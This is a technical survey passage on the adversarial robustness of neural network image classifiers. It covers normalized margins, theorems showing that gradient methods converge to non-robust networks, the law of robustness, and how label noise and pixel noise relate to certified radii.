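The network classified every training image correctly at all five stages. Between epochs 38 and 10,000, the normalized margin grew 21-fold. The loss implies that the smallest output margin grew at least 80-fold, from at most about 25 (at a loss of 10⁻¹⁰) to about 2,030 (at a loss of 10⁻⁸⁸²). The growth beyond the factor of 21 came from larger weights, which don't move the decision boundary.

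Test accuracy fell slightly, although margin-based theories of generalization would suggest an improvement. The normalized margin also rose in a network with biases in every layer, which the theorem doesn't cover, and in a larger network trained on CIFAR-10.

Lyu and Li then attacked the networks from all five stages and plotted the share of images still classified correctly at each Euclidean distance. On training images, longer training improved robustness at every stage for distances below about 0.3. Beyond that, it still helped through the first four stages, but at some distances the fifth network was little or no more robust than the previous three. On test images, the five curves were almost indistinguishable below 0.2. At larger distances they separated, and the final network was always clearly more robust than the one from epoch 38. The curves are upper limits on the true robust accuracy,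 but their shapes stayed the same when Lyu and Li varied the attack's settings.

### How much the normalized margin guarantees here

The normalized margin of this network is not itself a certified radius, because the measurement used the convolution weights as a plain list. For kernels of 5×5 and 3×3, the true layer norms can be up to 5 and 3 times larger than the norms of those lists. Having several classes adds a factor of √2. If the pooling windows don't overlap, the guaranteed radius for every training image is

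0.00118 / (5 · 3 · √2) ≈ 0.00006

One brightness step in a single pixel is about 70 times as large, and the distances at which the measured curves separate, 0.2 to 0.3, are several thousand times as large.

This gap arises partly because the Frobenius norm overstates how far a wide layer can stretch an input, and partly because the guarantee multiplies worst cases that don't occur together. The guarantee also uses the smallest output margin in the training set, while the curves include images with much larger margins.

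These causes explain why the guarantee is small, but not why measured robustness grew so much less than 21-fold. For any homogeneous network, the input margin is at least the normalized margin divided by β, where β is the network's Lipschitz constant with its weights rescaled to norm 1. Lyu and Li suggest that β also changes during training, at least near the data. If β rose 21-fold along with the normalized margin, the bound would stay the same. They propose combining long training with methods that limit the Lipschitz constant.

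### Data on which a large normalized margin hurts

Raising a lower bound doesn't necessarily raise the quantity it bounds. *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) describes data for which seeking a large normalized margin leads to a network with much smaller input margins than necessary.

Their introductory example has d training points in d dimensions, all perpendicular to each other. For d = 784, point i has the value 28 in coordinate i and zero everywhere else. Half of the points have positive labels and half have negative ones. Both networks below have one hidden neuron per point, and add the outputs of the positive neurons and subtract those of the negative ones. The norms refer to the best way of dividing each neuron's weights between the two layers, which doesn't affect the function:

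| | With biases | Without biases |
|---|---|---|
| Output of neuron i | max(0, xᵢ/14 − 1) | max(0, xᵢ/28) |
| Output margin at every point | 1 | 1 |
| ‖θ‖² | 1,572 | 56 |
| Normalized margin | 0.00064 | 0.018 |
| Input margin at every point | 14 | 1.41 |

Compared with the network with biases, the network without them has a normalized margin 28 times as large but an input margin only a tenth as large. The biases keep all but one neuron switched off around each point. To change the label, an attacker has to switch that neuron off or switch another one on, and either takes a step of 14. Without biases, all the other neurons are on the verge of switching on. Adding 1/7 to each of the 392 coordinates that belong to negative points is a step of length 2√2, or about 2.83. This raises each negative neuron's output by only 0.005, but together these increases lower the score of a positive point from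 1 to −1, so half the step is enough to reach the boundary.

This example only compares two hand-built networks. The theorem covers every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network of any width, under these assumptions:

- The m training points all have length √d.
- Each label belongs to at least a fixed share c of the points.
- The points are nearly perpendicular: m ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1)), where p is the largest absolute inner product between two different points.

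For exactly perpendicular points, the last condition allows about d/3 of them. For random points on the sphere, it allows roughly √d.

Vardi and colleagues prove that one can then change the label of every training point by subtracting a single vector z from positive points and adding it to negative ones. The length of z is at most a constant times √(d/(c²m)). If m grows in proportion to d and the inner products stay bounded, the length of z stays bounded as d grows. For random points, it grows roughly as d^(1/4).

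A much more robust network exists for the same data. If the inner product of any two different data points is at most a·d in absolute value, for some a < 1, a two-layer network with m neurons can fit every point so that each must move more than (1 − a)√d/4 before its predicted label changes. No network could raise this distance beyond a constant multiple of √d, since the points are at most 2√d apart.

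### Why the proof works

By the second KKT condition, the weight vector of every hidden neuron is a weighted sum of training points. For neurons that raise the score, positive points have a plus sign in this sum and negative points have a minus sign, and the signs are reversed for neurons that lower the score. The perturbation z is a small multiple of the sum of all positive points minus the sum of all negative ones.

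Suppose an attacker subtracts z from a positive point. The proof follows the score in three steps:

1. The point starts with an output margin of exactly 1, because under these assumptions no training point can have a larger one.
2. The inputs to the neurons that raise the score do not increase. Each training point in such a neuron's weights has a large inner product with its own term in z, and the inner products with all the other terms are too small to cancel it.
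3. The inputs to the neurons that lower the score increase for the same reason. Some of these neurons may be switched off at first, but their inputs can't be far below zero. One part of z brings them up to zero, and the rest then reduces the score by at least 2.

A short z is enough to bring the score to −1 or below because it consists of m nearly perpendicular pieces. Their total effect on the score grows in proportion to m, but their combined length grows only as √m.

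The vector z depends on the training data and not on the particular network, so the same perturbation works on every network that gradient flow could reach. This agrees with two known properties of adversarial examples: one perturbation can fool a network on many images, and it often fools other networks too.

The theorem is consistent with the lower bound. Gradient flow still raises the normalized margin, and every input margin exceeds the resulting guarantee. But keeping a neuron switched off near the other points requires larger weights, so a robust network of this kind has a smaller normalized margin.

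The proof requires fewer points than dimensions, which is a serious restriction, since MNIST has 60,000 training images of only 784 pixels each. Vardi and colleagues extended the proof to larger datasets in which only the points with the smallest output margin meet the conditions, but one can't tell in advance when that will happen. They also tested random data with up to d^1.5 points, for dimensions from 100 to 1,000. A single perturbation much shorter than √d changed the labels of all the points whose output margin was within 10% of the smallest, which made up at least 92% of the data. With as many points as dimensions, networks with 100 to 8,000 neurons were about equally easy to fool.

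### Clusters and test points

In *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*, Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) removed the limit on the number of training points relative to the dimension and extended the result to new data. Their data form k clusters, each with a single label. The cluster centres have length √d and are nearly perpendicular to each other, and each point is a centre plus normally distributed noise. The training set needs at least k·(ln d)² points, enough to include every cluster, and may have many more than d.

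For large d, every KKT point of a two-layer ReLU network then classifies new points correctly with high probability, even if the network's weights far outnumber the training points. But a single perturbation, no longer than a constant times √(d/(c²k)), changes the network's label for almost every new point, where c is the fraction of clusters with the less common label. A network with one neuron per cluster could withstand perturbations of length up to √d/8.

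For 900 perpendicular clusters in d = 10,000 dimensions, with very little noise, a linear classifier can be built by adding the positive centres, subtracting the negative ones and dividing by d. Its weight vector has length √(900/10,000) = 0.3, and its score at every centre is 1 or −1, so its input margin is 1/0.3, or about 3.3. The robust network guarantees a margin of 12.5. Frei and colleagues show that ReLU networks at KKT points are sensitive to all k cluster directions at once, much like this linear classifier, while the robust network responds to only one near each point. If the clusters are compact, even giving each point the label of its nearest training example would be far more robust than the trained network.

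These theorems describe the end of infinitely long training. *Feature Averaging* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) studies gradient descent over a finite number of steps, starting from small random weights, with fixed output weights and exactly perpendicular cluster centres. Each hidden neuron came to point towards a nearly equally weighted average of the centres with one label. When the network was instead trained to identify the individual cluster, it learned the centres separately, and the two-class classifier derived from it was robust up to a distance proportional to √d. The loss of robustness therefore depends on the labels as well as on the network and the training method.

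### A different activation function

Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, kept the two labels and changed the ReLU. For a neuron with weight vector w, their polynomial ReLU computes

max(0, w·x)^p / ‖w‖^(p−1)

With p = 1, this is the ordinary ReLU. For inputs of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU's output by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x, so the neuron responds weakly to inputs that point in directions other than w's.

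The network is still homogeneous, of order 2, but the change affects which functions need large weights. Suppose one label has 100 clusters with perpendicular centres of length 1, and the network should output 1 at each centre. It can use one neuron that points towards their average or 100 neurons with one centre each. With the best division between layers, the sums of the squared weights are:

| Activation | One averaging neuron | One neuron per cluster |
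|---|---|---|
| ReLU (p = 1) | 20 | 200 |
| p = 2 | 200 | 200 |
| p = 3 | 2,000 | 200 |

The averaging neuron has a cosine of only 0.1 with each centre, and raising this to the power p makes it much smaller. Averaging gives a larger normalized margin than separate neurons with the ReLU, but a smaller one with p = 3.

The two solutions differ greatly in robustness. Min and Vidal proved that, with K clusters and little noise, the averaging classifier fails under a change of size about 1/√K, while the classifier with separate neurons withstands changes of almost √2/2, or about 0.71. With 100 clusters, the averaging classifier fails under a change of about 0.1.

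In 2024, they could only conjecture that training would find these classifiers. Their analysis of early training, when the network's weights are still small, shows why it might. A neuron turns towards a sum of the centres that activate it, each weighted by its cosine with the neuron to the power p − 1. Suppose a neuron has cosines of 0.8 and 0.6 to two centres of its own label. If p = 1, the centres are weighted equally, and the neuron turns towards their average. If p = 2, they are weighted by 0.8 and 0.6, which gives the neuron's current direction, so it doesn't turn. If p = 3, they are weighted by 0.64 and 0.36, and the neuron turns towards the nearer centre.

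Li and colleagues confirmed the ReLU half of the conjecture in their setting. In *Gradient Flow Provably Learns Robust Classifiers for Orthonormal GMMs*, Min and Vidal (2025) proved the other half for p > 2. Their proof assumes small initial weights with equal norms in the two layers of each neuron, little noise within clusters, and squared-error loss instead of cross-entropy. They also proved that no classifier can reliably withstand changes of size √2/2 on these data. The centres are √2 apart, so an attacker who can move points half that distance can push those of one label or the other across any boundary.

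Real images fit these assumptions poorly. In the 2024 experiments, networks learned to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, with each digit serving as a cluster. Networks with larger p resisted ℓ∞ attacks better and were slightly more accurate on unaltered images. But their neurons did not learn the individual digits, so the theorem doesn't explain the improvement. The experiments also tested only particular attacks and did not certify robustness.

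### How slowly the boundary moves

Even where the KKT point is robust, gradient descent may take a very long time to get close to it. In the two-neuron network of Smorodinsky and colleagues, the ideal boundary is at 0. Once each neuron responds to only one of the two examples, the boundary is at

x* = (b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator approaches a constant that depends on the initial weights, and the denominator grows only as ln t, where t is the number of steps. The distance from the best possible input margin therefore shrinks in proportion to 1/ln t. Smorodinsky and colleagues proved this for almost every starting point at which the network classifies both examples correctly. They describe it as the first explicit lower bound of this kind for a nonlinear model.

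If the biases start at zero, as is common, and the two weights have the right signs, the boundary starts at exactly 0. Training then moves it away, because the neuron with the smaller weight has the larger loss and changes faster. The boundary moves slowly back toward 0 only after the two neurons' losses have become nearly equal.

In 10,000 simulated runs with random initial weights, 2,368 networks learned to classify both examples. For about 10% of these, the numerator settles at 1 or more. To bring the boundary within 0.01 of its ideal position, the denominator must then reach 100, which takes more than 10⁴⁰ steps.

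However, the network reaches most of the possible robustness much sooner. With a numerator of 1 and the learning rate of 0.05 used in the simulations, the denominator is about 15 after 20 million steps. The boundary is then about 0.07 from the centre, and the input margin is 0.93 out of a possible 1. In this example, the slow rate mainly affects the last few per cent. Smorodinsky and colleagues argue, but have not proved, that larger networks are unlikely to converge faster, since they may contain such a pair of neurons.

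Dividing the learning rate by the loss, as in the MNIST experiment, is known to improve the convergence rate of linear classifiers from 1/ln t to 1/t. This improvement is not guaranteed for nonlinear networks. Smorodinsky and colleagues warn that the larger steps can overshoot and switch ReLUs off permanently.

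## CIFAR-10 with random labels: how label noise shrinks the margin

If a classifier gives two inputs different labels, their input margins cannot add up to more than the distance r between them. Otherwise some point on the line between them would lie within both margins, and the classifier would have to give it both labels. Certified radii never exceed input margins, so the same limit applies to them. The argument doesn't depend on a network, score or Lipschitz constant, and it holds whether the labels are right or wrong. The margin budget that Brau and colleagues describe for scores with a limited slope is a special case.

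So no classifier can fit all its training points and be robust at every one of them beyond half the smallest distance between differently labelled points. *The Cost of Robustness* (2025) uses this half-distance to measure how well separated a dataset is. Lassance, Gripon and colleagues (2019) point out in *Structural Robustness for Deep Learning Architectures* that a classifier that copies the label of the nearest training example reaches this limit.

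### What one wrong label does

Suppose 1,000 training points fall into two classes that are 10 apart, so that every point can have an input margin of 5. If one point is given the wrong label and its nearest neighbour is 0.1 away, any classifier that fits every label must have a margin of 0.05 or less at one of these two points. The smallest margin in the dataset has then fallen by a factor of at least 100.

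The other 998 points may lose very little margin. If they are all at least 4 away from the mislabelled point, a classifier can enclose that point in a ball of radius 0.05 and change nothing else. The 998 points then keep margins of at least 3.95, so 99.8% of the training set is still robust at radius 1. A quantile such as the median, or the certified robust accuracy at a stated radius, therefore describes a noisy dataset better than the minimum margin does. The normalized margin that Lyu and Li tracked depends on the smallest output margin, so a single wrong label can determine its value.

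### How far apart real classes are

With correct labels, image classes are well separated. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, measured the smallest ℓ∞ distance between images with different labels in four datasets:

| Dataset | Between a test and a training image | Between two training images | Usual attack size |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.812 | 0.737 | 0.1 |
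| Restricted ImageNet (a subset of the classes) | 0.224 | 0.180 | 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.220 | 0.212 | 0.031 |
| SVHN | 0.110 | 0.094 | 0.031 |

Any two CIFAR-10 training images from different classes therefore differ by at least 54 brightness steps in some colour value. Even half of each distance is larger than the usual attack size. Euclidean distance is never smaller than ℓ∞ distance, so the classes are at least as far apart in Euclidean distance.

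Wrong labels already affect two of these rows. SVHN contains one image twice, with different labels, so its true minimum is zero and no classifier can fit both copies. The figure of 0.094 excludes this pair and one very noisy image. Restricted ImageNet has three duplicate pairs.

Yang and colleagues also proved, as Huster and colleagues had, that if classes are well separated, a classifier can be correct on every image and robust up to half the distance between classes. They conclude that the usual loss of accuracy in robust networks comes from the training methods, not the data. Their measurements cover only the images in these curated datasets, and other possible photographs may include closer pairs from different classes.

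Lassance and colleagues counted the pairs of differently labelled training images that are incompatible with a given Lipschitz constant in ℓ∞ distance. They assumed that the network outputs exactly 1 for the true class and 0 for the others, so a pair at distance r requires a constant of at least 1/r. For the closest CIFAR-10 pair, this is 1/0.212, or about 4.7, which fits their finding that the constant must exceed about 4 before the training error can reach zero. This requirement depends on the fixed outputs, and a network with a smaller constant can still classify both images correctly with smaller output margins.

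People make many more labelling errors than the few duplicates suggest. Wei and colleagues (2022) had three people label each CIFAR image and took the majority vote. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) reports that about 9% of the resulting CIFAR-10 labels and about 40% of the CIFAR-100 labels were wrong. These rates are for the new labels, not the ones that come with the datasets. For CIFAR-10, 9% would be 4,500 of the 50,000 training images.

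Completely random labels remove the separation between classes. With ten classes, an image's nearest neighbour has a different label nine times out of ten, so the distance to the nearest image, whatever its original class, now limits the margin.

### AlexNet with true and random labels

In *Spectrally-normalized margin bounds for neural networks*, Bartlett, Foster and Telgarsky (2017) trained AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with the true labels and again with random ones. Both times they used plain stochastic gradient descent with a learning rate of 0.01 and no weight decay or batch normalization.

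The product of the spectral norms was larger with random labels, and it kept growing after the gap between test and training error had levelled off. The published curves are rescaled, so they show the product's relative growth but not its actual size. The ratio of the product to the output margins did not grow, and even fell during training. This agrees with Lyu and Li's later theorem that output margins eventually grow faster than the matching power of the weight norm.

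At the end of training, the two networks had similar distributions of output margins. The difference appeared only after Bartlett and colleagues divided each margin by a measure of the size of the weights, which they call the spectral complexity. For AlexNet it is

R = (‖W₁‖₂ ⋯ ‖W_L‖₂) · ( Σᵢ (‖Wᵢ‖₂,₁ / ‖Wᵢ‖₂)^(2/3) )^(3/2)

where ‖W‖₂,₁ is the sum of the lengths of the rows of W. The first factor is the product bound, and the second is never below 1. In the hand-worked network with W₁ = diag(2, 1) and w₂ = (1, −2), the factors are 4.47 and 3.51, so R is 15.7. The output margin of 4 becomes 0.25 after division by R, compared with a certified radius of 0.894. (Bartlett and colleagues also adjust for the size of the inputs, which is the same for both sets of labels.)

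After this division, the margins of the network trained on random labels were clearly smaller. The certified radii must have shrunk too, since the output margins were similar and the product bound was larger. Nobody measured the true distances to the decision boundary in this experiment, and they may have shrunk by a different factor.

The two-point limit helps explain why the product was larger. If two differently labelled images both have output margins of 5, a two-class score must have a slope of at least 1 somewhere between them when they are 10 apart, and at least 5 when they are 2 apart. A network that fits random labels with the usual output margins must therefore be steeper, and the product bound is always at least as large as the steepest slope.

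The labels affected the normalized margins more than the images did. With true labels, the margins on MNIST were far larger than those on CIFAR-10, but with random labels they were slightly smaller. CIFAR-100 with its true labels had normalized margins about as small as CIFAR-10 with random ones, so small normalized margins don't prove that labels are wrong.

Bartlett and colleagues describe the margin as the distance an input must move before its predicted label changes, although an output margin divided by a norm product is only a lower bound on that distance. A small test supports the connection between margin and robustness: random noise changed the predicted label in 5.86% of cases for the 100 CIFAR-10 images with the lowest margins, but in only 0.04% for images with high margins.

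Their main theorem bounds the error rate on new, unaltered images by the share of training images with an output margin below some γ, plus a term that grows with R/γ. It does not bound how far one image can move before the network changes its label.

### The law of robustness

AlexNet fitted random labels with a steep function, but perhaps a better network could fit them with a gentle one. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved that this takes a very large number of parameters. If a network with p parameters fits n noisy labels in d dimensions, its Lipschitz constant is, up to constants and logarithms, at least

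(ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- The labels lie between −1 and 1 and contain noise. Their variance for a given input averages σ², which is above zero.
- The network fits the data below the noise level, with a mean squared error of at most σ² − ε on the training set.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry: a function with Lipschitz constant L differs from its average by t or more with probability at most 2·exp(−dt²/(2cL²)), for some constant c. Uniform points on a sphere satisfy this, as do suitably scaled normal distributions and mixtures of a limited number of such distributions.
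- The parameters are at most polynomially large in n and d, and a small change in them changes the function only slightly.

Suppose n = 10,000, d = 1,000 and ε/σ is about 1. With p = 10,000 parameters, one per label, √(nd/p) is about 32. Lowering it to 1 requires p = nd = 10 million parameters. Fitting noisy labels smoothly therefore requires about d times as many parameters as merely fitting them.

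The proof first bounds the chance that a single function fits n random labels of 1 and −1. In high dimensions, isoperimetry makes a function with a small Lipschitz constant L almost constant. For L = 1, d = 1,000 and c = 1, it differs from its average by 0.1 or more on at most 1.3% of inputs. The probability that such a function fits the labels is therefore very small, about exp(−nd/L²), ignoring constants. Among N functions, the chance that at least one fits is at most N times as large. A network with p parameters can represent roughly eᵖ noticeably different functions, so p has to be at least about nd/L².

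Bubeck and Sellke compared the law with real data but called the comparison "highly speculative". They assumed that MNIST images effectively vary in 15 to 150 dimensions, which gives an estimate of 1 to 10 million parameters. In earlier experiments, accurate and robust MNIST networks had appeared at between 200,000 and 3 million parameters.

The ImageNet estimate of 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters is based on 14 million images. The usual training set for the 1,000 classes has about 1.3 million, which lowers the estimate to between 10⁹ and 10¹⁰. LipNeXt's two billion parameters fall within this range, but the law only gives the number of parameters necessary for robustness, which may not be sufficient.

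### Bounded weights and other versions of the law

For a network with D layers, the general law gives a bound of √(nd/(Dp)), which weakens with depth. If the product of the layers' spectral norms is at most B (counting any norm below 1 as 1), Bubeck and Sellke get √(nd/(p·log B)) instead. Because the bound depends on the logarithm of B, even a large product lowers it fairly little. For the AlexNet product of 792,792, log B is 13.6, which makes the bound 3.7 times smaller than √(nd/p).

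Some limit on the weights is necessary in general, because Bubeck and Sellke found three-layer networks with enormous weights that violate the law. Two-layer networks need no such limit. In *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights*, Shmalo (2026) proved that a two-layer ReLU network with m neurons needs a Lipschitz constant of order √(n/m), up to a logarithmic factor, however large its weights are. Each ReLU creates a crease in the function, and creases in different places cannot cancel each other. The slope of a function with Lipschitz constant L can change by at most 2L at a crease, so the same function can be written with bounded weights.

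Husain and Balle (2021), in *A Law of Robustness for Weight-bounded Neural Networks*, had proved the same rate for two-layer networks with bounded weights. If the output weights have length at most A and each hidden neuron's weights have length at most B, the Lipschitz constant is at least (c/(AB))·√(n/k) for k neurons. In their general theorem, c is only about 0.007. With 100 labels per neuron and A = B = 1, the guaranteed minimum is roughly 0.07 or less, which rules out very little. These laws are better at describing how robustness scales with size than at predicting its value for a particular network.

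The factor d in the bound depends on the assumption of isoperimetry. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops that assumption and gets a bound of order √(n/p). In the example with 10,000 labels and 10,000 parameters, the bound falls from 32 to 1.

All these versions require outputs close to 1 and −1, while a classifier only needs the right sign. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) therefore proves a law for the average input margin, which stays the same when the scores are rescaled. The law covers finite families of classifiers, where p is the logarithm of the number of classifiers. Suppose every classifier in the family has an error rate of at least ε on new inputs. If one classifier's error rate on the training data is lower than the lowest of these rates by ε, its average input margin is at most of order √(p/(nd)) in high dimensions. With p = n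 and d = 1,000, this is about 0.03 times an unspecified constant. A large average margin again requires about nd parameters.

Their experiments used networks with hidden layers of 128 to 2,048 neurons that fitted at least 99% of the training data. On CIFAR-10, the average distance at which an attack succeeded rose with width and then levelled off. The average output margin divided by a Lipschitz bound followed the same pattern. The networks were trained on the original labels, so the results show the benefit of width but do not test the effect of label noise.

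### When a network fits every wrong label

Paleka and Sanyal proved a more direct result about label noise, which applies to any classifier that fits the whole training set. Suppose that N balls of radius ρ/2 cover all possible inputs, and that each training label is wrong with probability η. If the number of training examples is at least

(8N/η) · ln(2N/δ)

then, with probability at least 1 − δ, an attacker who can move inputs by ρ can cause errors on at least a quarter of them. For N = 100, η = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this takes about 66,000 examples.

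The proof uses a set of balls that each contain a reasonable share of the data and together cover much of it. With enough examples, each of these balls contains a mislabelled training point. Any two points in the same ball are at most ρ apart, so an attacker can move every correctly classified point in the ball onto the mislabelled one.

For images, N is far too large for the theorem to apply in practice. With ρ = 0.2 in ℓ∞ distance, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem would need 10⁷⁸⁴ MNIST images. Counting cubes with sides of 0.2 gives 5⁷⁸⁴, or about 10⁵⁴⁸, which is still far too many to collect. Yet networks trained on only 50,000 MNIST images became much easier to attack as the share of wrong labels rose.

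The theorem also fits results on CIFAR-10 badly. Attacks of size 0.001 caused 80% errors on a network trained with 70% label noise. With 10% noise, the same error rate required attacks of size 0.004. If the data filled k dimensions, an attack four times as large should compensate for 4ᵏ times less noise. The noise was 7 times lower, so k would be about 1.4, which is far too low for photographs.

No general theorem can close this gap. Paleka and Sanyal proved that for uniform points on a sphere, some classifier can fit 1.01ᵈ noisy examples while the share of inputs open to attack approaches zero as d grows. For CIFAR-10, where d = 3,072, that is about 2 × 10¹³ examples. The points are so far apart that a tiny region around each mislabelled one affects almost no others. Trained networks apparently misclassify much larger regions than they need to. Paleka and Sanyal conjecture that even networks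 with one hidden layer do this.

Robustness also depends on the kind of label noise. Paleka and Sanyal trained some ResNet34 networks to fit the human-annotated CIFAR labels that Wei and colleagues collected, and others to fit labels with the same share of uniformly random errors. The random errors reduced robustness more. On CIFAR-10, the network trained with human errors was almost as robust as one trained on clean labels. People mostly mislabelled unusual images, which probably have few close neighbours whose margins could shrink. Experiments with random labels may therefore exaggerate the harm from ordinary labelling mistakes.

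### Can a norm constraint keep wrong labels out?

The two-point limit shrinks margins only if the classifier fits both labels. A network can avoid this shrinkage by not fitting the wrong label. Qian and Wegman (2018) argue in *L2-Nonexpansive Neural Networks* that limiting the Lipschitz constant encourages this.

In these networks, each class score has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, so the output margins of two differently labelled images at distance r can add up to at most 2r. Fitting a wrong label therefore limits the margins of correctly labelled images nearby. Because the loss rewards a large average margin, leaving the wrong label unfitted can give a lower loss. Without the Lipschitz constraint, training could fit the wrong label and still make the margins of both the mislabelled image and its neighbours arbitrarily large by steepening the function.

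Qian and Wegman replaced part of the MNIST training labels with random ones and measured accuracy on correctly labelled test images. The third column gives the best result among networks with weight decay, dropout (randomly switching off neurons during training), early stopping or all three:

| Random labels | Ordinary network | Best with standard remedies | Constrained network | Its average output margin in training |
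|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.4% | 99.3% | 98.7% | 2.84 |
| 25% | 90.4% | 98.0% | 98.5% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 65.5% | 88.3% | 96.0% | 0.58 |
| 75% | 41.5% | 75.2% | 93.1% | 0.86 |
| 100% | 9.7% | 9.4% | 11.9% | 0.09 |

The constrained network lost less than 6 points of accuracy when three quarters of the labels were random, while the ordinary network lost 58. But label noise still reduced the constrained network's margins. Its certified radius is half the output margin, and the average radius on training images fell from 1.42 with clean labels to 0.29 with 50% random labels. The average was somewhat larger with 75% random labels, perhaps because the margins also depend on the settings of the loss.

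Those settings turn out to be essential. With half the labels random, Qian and Wegman varied the weight that the loss gives to large margins:

| Training labels fitted | Average output margin in training | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 98.7% | 0.17 | 79.0% |
| 89.4% | 0.22 | 86.3% |
| 70.1% | 0.36 | 93.4% |
| 59.8% | 0.58 | 96.0% |

A network that recognized every digit would match about 55% of these labels: the half that are unchanged and a tenth of the random ones. The network in the last row comes close to this, so it did not fit most of the wrong labels. The network in the first row had the same constraint but fitted nearly all of them. The constraint alone therefore doesn't prevent a network from fitting wrong labels. Under the constraint, fitting them reduces the margin, and the loss determines whether the network fits them anyway.

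These results are compatible with the law of robustness, which implies that a network with a small Lipschitz constant and too few parameters cannot bring its outputs close to noisy labels of 1 and −1. Such a network can still get the signs right with very small outputs, as in the first row. The version by von Berg and colleagues allows for this because it limits the average margin instead of the fit.

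Other methods can also keep a network from fitting noise. Bubeck and Sellke note that their law does not apply if training stops at the noise level. Early stopping alone produced the 75.2% in the table for 75% random labels. Paleka and Sanyal cite experiments by Zhu and colleagues (2021) in which networks trained on adversarial examples did not memorize wrong labels.

Qian and Wegman tested noisy labels only on MNIST, and the protection against them may reduce accuracy on harder data. An unusual image with a correct label can also lie close to images of another class, and fitting it then shrinks the margin as much as fitting a wrong label does. They suspect this is why their constrained networks were less accurate on clean data. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the constrained network reached 79.2% accuracy, compared with 95.0% for an ordinary one.

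## A noisy photograph: what a certified radius says about pixel noise

Unlike wrong labels, which affect what a network learns, pixel noise changes the photograph it has to classify. A certified radius guarantees that the label stays the same under any change up to a certain length, so it covers pixel noise only within that length. Because noise affects every pixel at once, small changes to each pixel can add up to a large length.

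Suppose a camera adds an independent random error with standard deviation σ to each of d pixel values. The squared length of the noise averages dσ², so the length is about σ√d. For Gaussian noise, the length hardly varies from one photograph to the next, with a standard deviation of only about 0.7σ however many pixels there are. A certified radius r therefore covers such noise only if σ is below about r/√d. The table gives σ in grey levels, the brightness steps from 0 to 255 in an ordinary image file:

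| Images | Pixel values | Length of noise with σ = 1 grey level | Largest σ within a radius of 36/255 | Largest σ within a radius of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 0.11 | 1.3 | 9.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.65 | 4.6 |
| ImageNet, 224 × 224 | 150,528 | 1.52 | 0.09 | 0.66 |

The last row assumes that the networks take 224 by 224 pixel images with values scaled from 0 to 1. Hu and colleagues used this image size for LiResNet, and writing the radius as 36/255 implies the 0-to-1 scale. LipNeXt builds on LiResNet's overall structure and a later version of its training recipe, so the row probably applies to it too.

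In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) illustrate that a change within a radius of 1 can alter one pixel by 255 grey levels, ten pixels by 80 each, 100 by 25 or 1,000 by 8.

Even saving a photograph as an ordinary file can move it further than the radius of 36/255, or about 0.14. Rounding to whole grey levels causes errors between −0.5 and 0.5, with a standard deviation of about 0.29. Over 150,528 values, these errors have a total length of about 0.44 after dividing by 255, which is three times the radius. A certificate with this radius for the saved photograph therefore doesn't cover the unrounded version. On a CIFAR-10 image, the rounding error has a length of only 0.06, which is within the radius.

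### Why random noise does less harm than its length suggests

If the norm of the noise exceeds the certified radius, the certificate gives no information about the label, which may well stay the same. Brau and colleagues note that adversarial changes rarely occur by chance unless they are large.

A linear classifier with weights w shows why. Gaussian noise n changes its score by w·n, which has standard deviation σ‖w‖. The noise therefore moves the input towards or away from the decision boundary by a distance of about σ, regardless of the number of pixels. Almost all of its length runs parallel to the boundary and has no effect. If the input margin is r, the label changes with probability

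Φ(−r/σ)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

If the input margin r is 36/255 and the noise has a standard deviation σ of 12 grey levels, then r/σ is 3. With a flat boundary, this noise changes the label in about 0.13% of cases, even though on a 224 × 224 photograph it is about 129 times as long as the distance to the boundary. For random noise and a flat boundary, we should therefore compare r with σ, not with σ√d.

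Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, asked how far an input must move in a random direction before its label changes. For linear classifiers, they proved that this distance is typically of order √d times the input margin, a factor of nearly 400 for ImageNet. The same holds for deep networks if the decision boundary is flat enough, as measured by the largest ball that touches the boundary from one side without crossing it. For a single random direction on a 224 × 224 image, their theorem requires the ball's radius to be at least 750,000 times the input margin.

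The experiments tested noise that is partly random and partly chosen by an attacker, by searching a random m-dimensional subspace for the shortest change that altered the label. In theory, this change should be √(d/m) times as long as the input margin, or ten times as long for m = d/100. For two small networks and two ImageNet networks, with 1,000 images each, the average result was within 10% of the prediction for every m between d and d/100. The experiments did not test smaller values of m, so they support the theory but don't directly confirm the factor of 400 for purely random noise. In one published example, random noise had to be clearly visible before the network classified a photograph of a cauliflower as an artichoke.

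The same result implies that noise can be dangerous even when an attacker has only a little freedom to choose it. Fawzi and colleagues made a network misclassify a photograph by adding only an imperceptible combination of the words "NIPS", "SPAIN" and "2016", repeated at different positions and sizes.

In *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓp and Gaussian noise*, Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018) extended the theory to other kinds of noise, including correlated Gaussian noise and rounding errors. They report that the theory's predictions were accurate for modern image networks.

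### What a Lipschitz constant says about random noise

If the boundary curves around the photograph, random noise can be as harmful as an attack. Suppose a network gives every image x′ the score R − ‖x′ − x‖, where x is the photograph and a negative score means a different label. The score has Lipschitz constant 1, and the photograph has an input margin of R. The boundary is at distance R in every direction, so noise almost always changes the label once σ√d is clearly above R. A Lipschitz constant alone therefore can't justify larger noise levels than those in the table.

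It does, however, limit how much the score varies from one noisy copy to another. A standard theorem, Gaussian concentration, states that if f has Lipschitz constant L, the chance that f(x + n) falls below its average by t or more is at most

exp(−t² / (2L²σ²))

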